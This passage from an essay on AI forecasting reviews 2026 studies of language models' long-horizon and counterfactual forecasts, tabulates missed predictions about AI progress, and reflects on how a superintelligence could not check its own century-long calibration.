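The evidence on longer horizons is mixed. In *Foundation or Formula?* (2026), three general-purpose models forecast 48 steps of an artificial process that had levelled off near 200. All three predicted a decline, to between 98 and 146 by the last step, and did far worse than a forecast that repeated the previous season's values. In *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026), two specially trained models scored lower on long horizons than on short ones (43.7 against 49.3, and 52.3 against 56.4), but a general model, GLM-5.3, scored higher (57.4 against 48.9). All these horizons are much shorter than the ones that worry DiGiovanni. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether good calibration on short-term, well-specified questions carries over to long-term, fuzzy ones.

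Decisions often depend on "if" questions, such as what a policy would do to crime rates. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI systems did significantly worse on these about a year ago, and that experts still think AI systems trail superforecasters. Purely causal forecasts are even harder to check, because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. To check them, the Forecasting Research Institute is using the strategy game *Freeciv*, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows.

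AI progress itself has been a notable failure for human and AI forecasters alike. Earlier in the summer of 2026, Alexander says, the best of both put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year at only 5%. Todd gives other examples:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| When AI would solve a problem like the Millennium problems | About 2054 (median of AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |
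| Best score on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

This case seems to favor wide intervals, since the process had no close precedent and sharp forecasts missed badly. But AI company leaders were only a little too optimistic, so sharp forecasting wasn't hopeless. Todd attributes some of his errors to not knowing whether progress would continue at the faster rate seen since 2024 or return to the older one. More data from before 2024 wouldn't have settled this, because the question was which past years were comparable.

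A superintelligence would face the same question about its own effects on the world. It could make a million forecasts about 2126 today and be right about most of them, but it couldn't check its calibration on these century-long forecasts until 2126. By then, its own actions might have made the old cases a poor guide to new ones.
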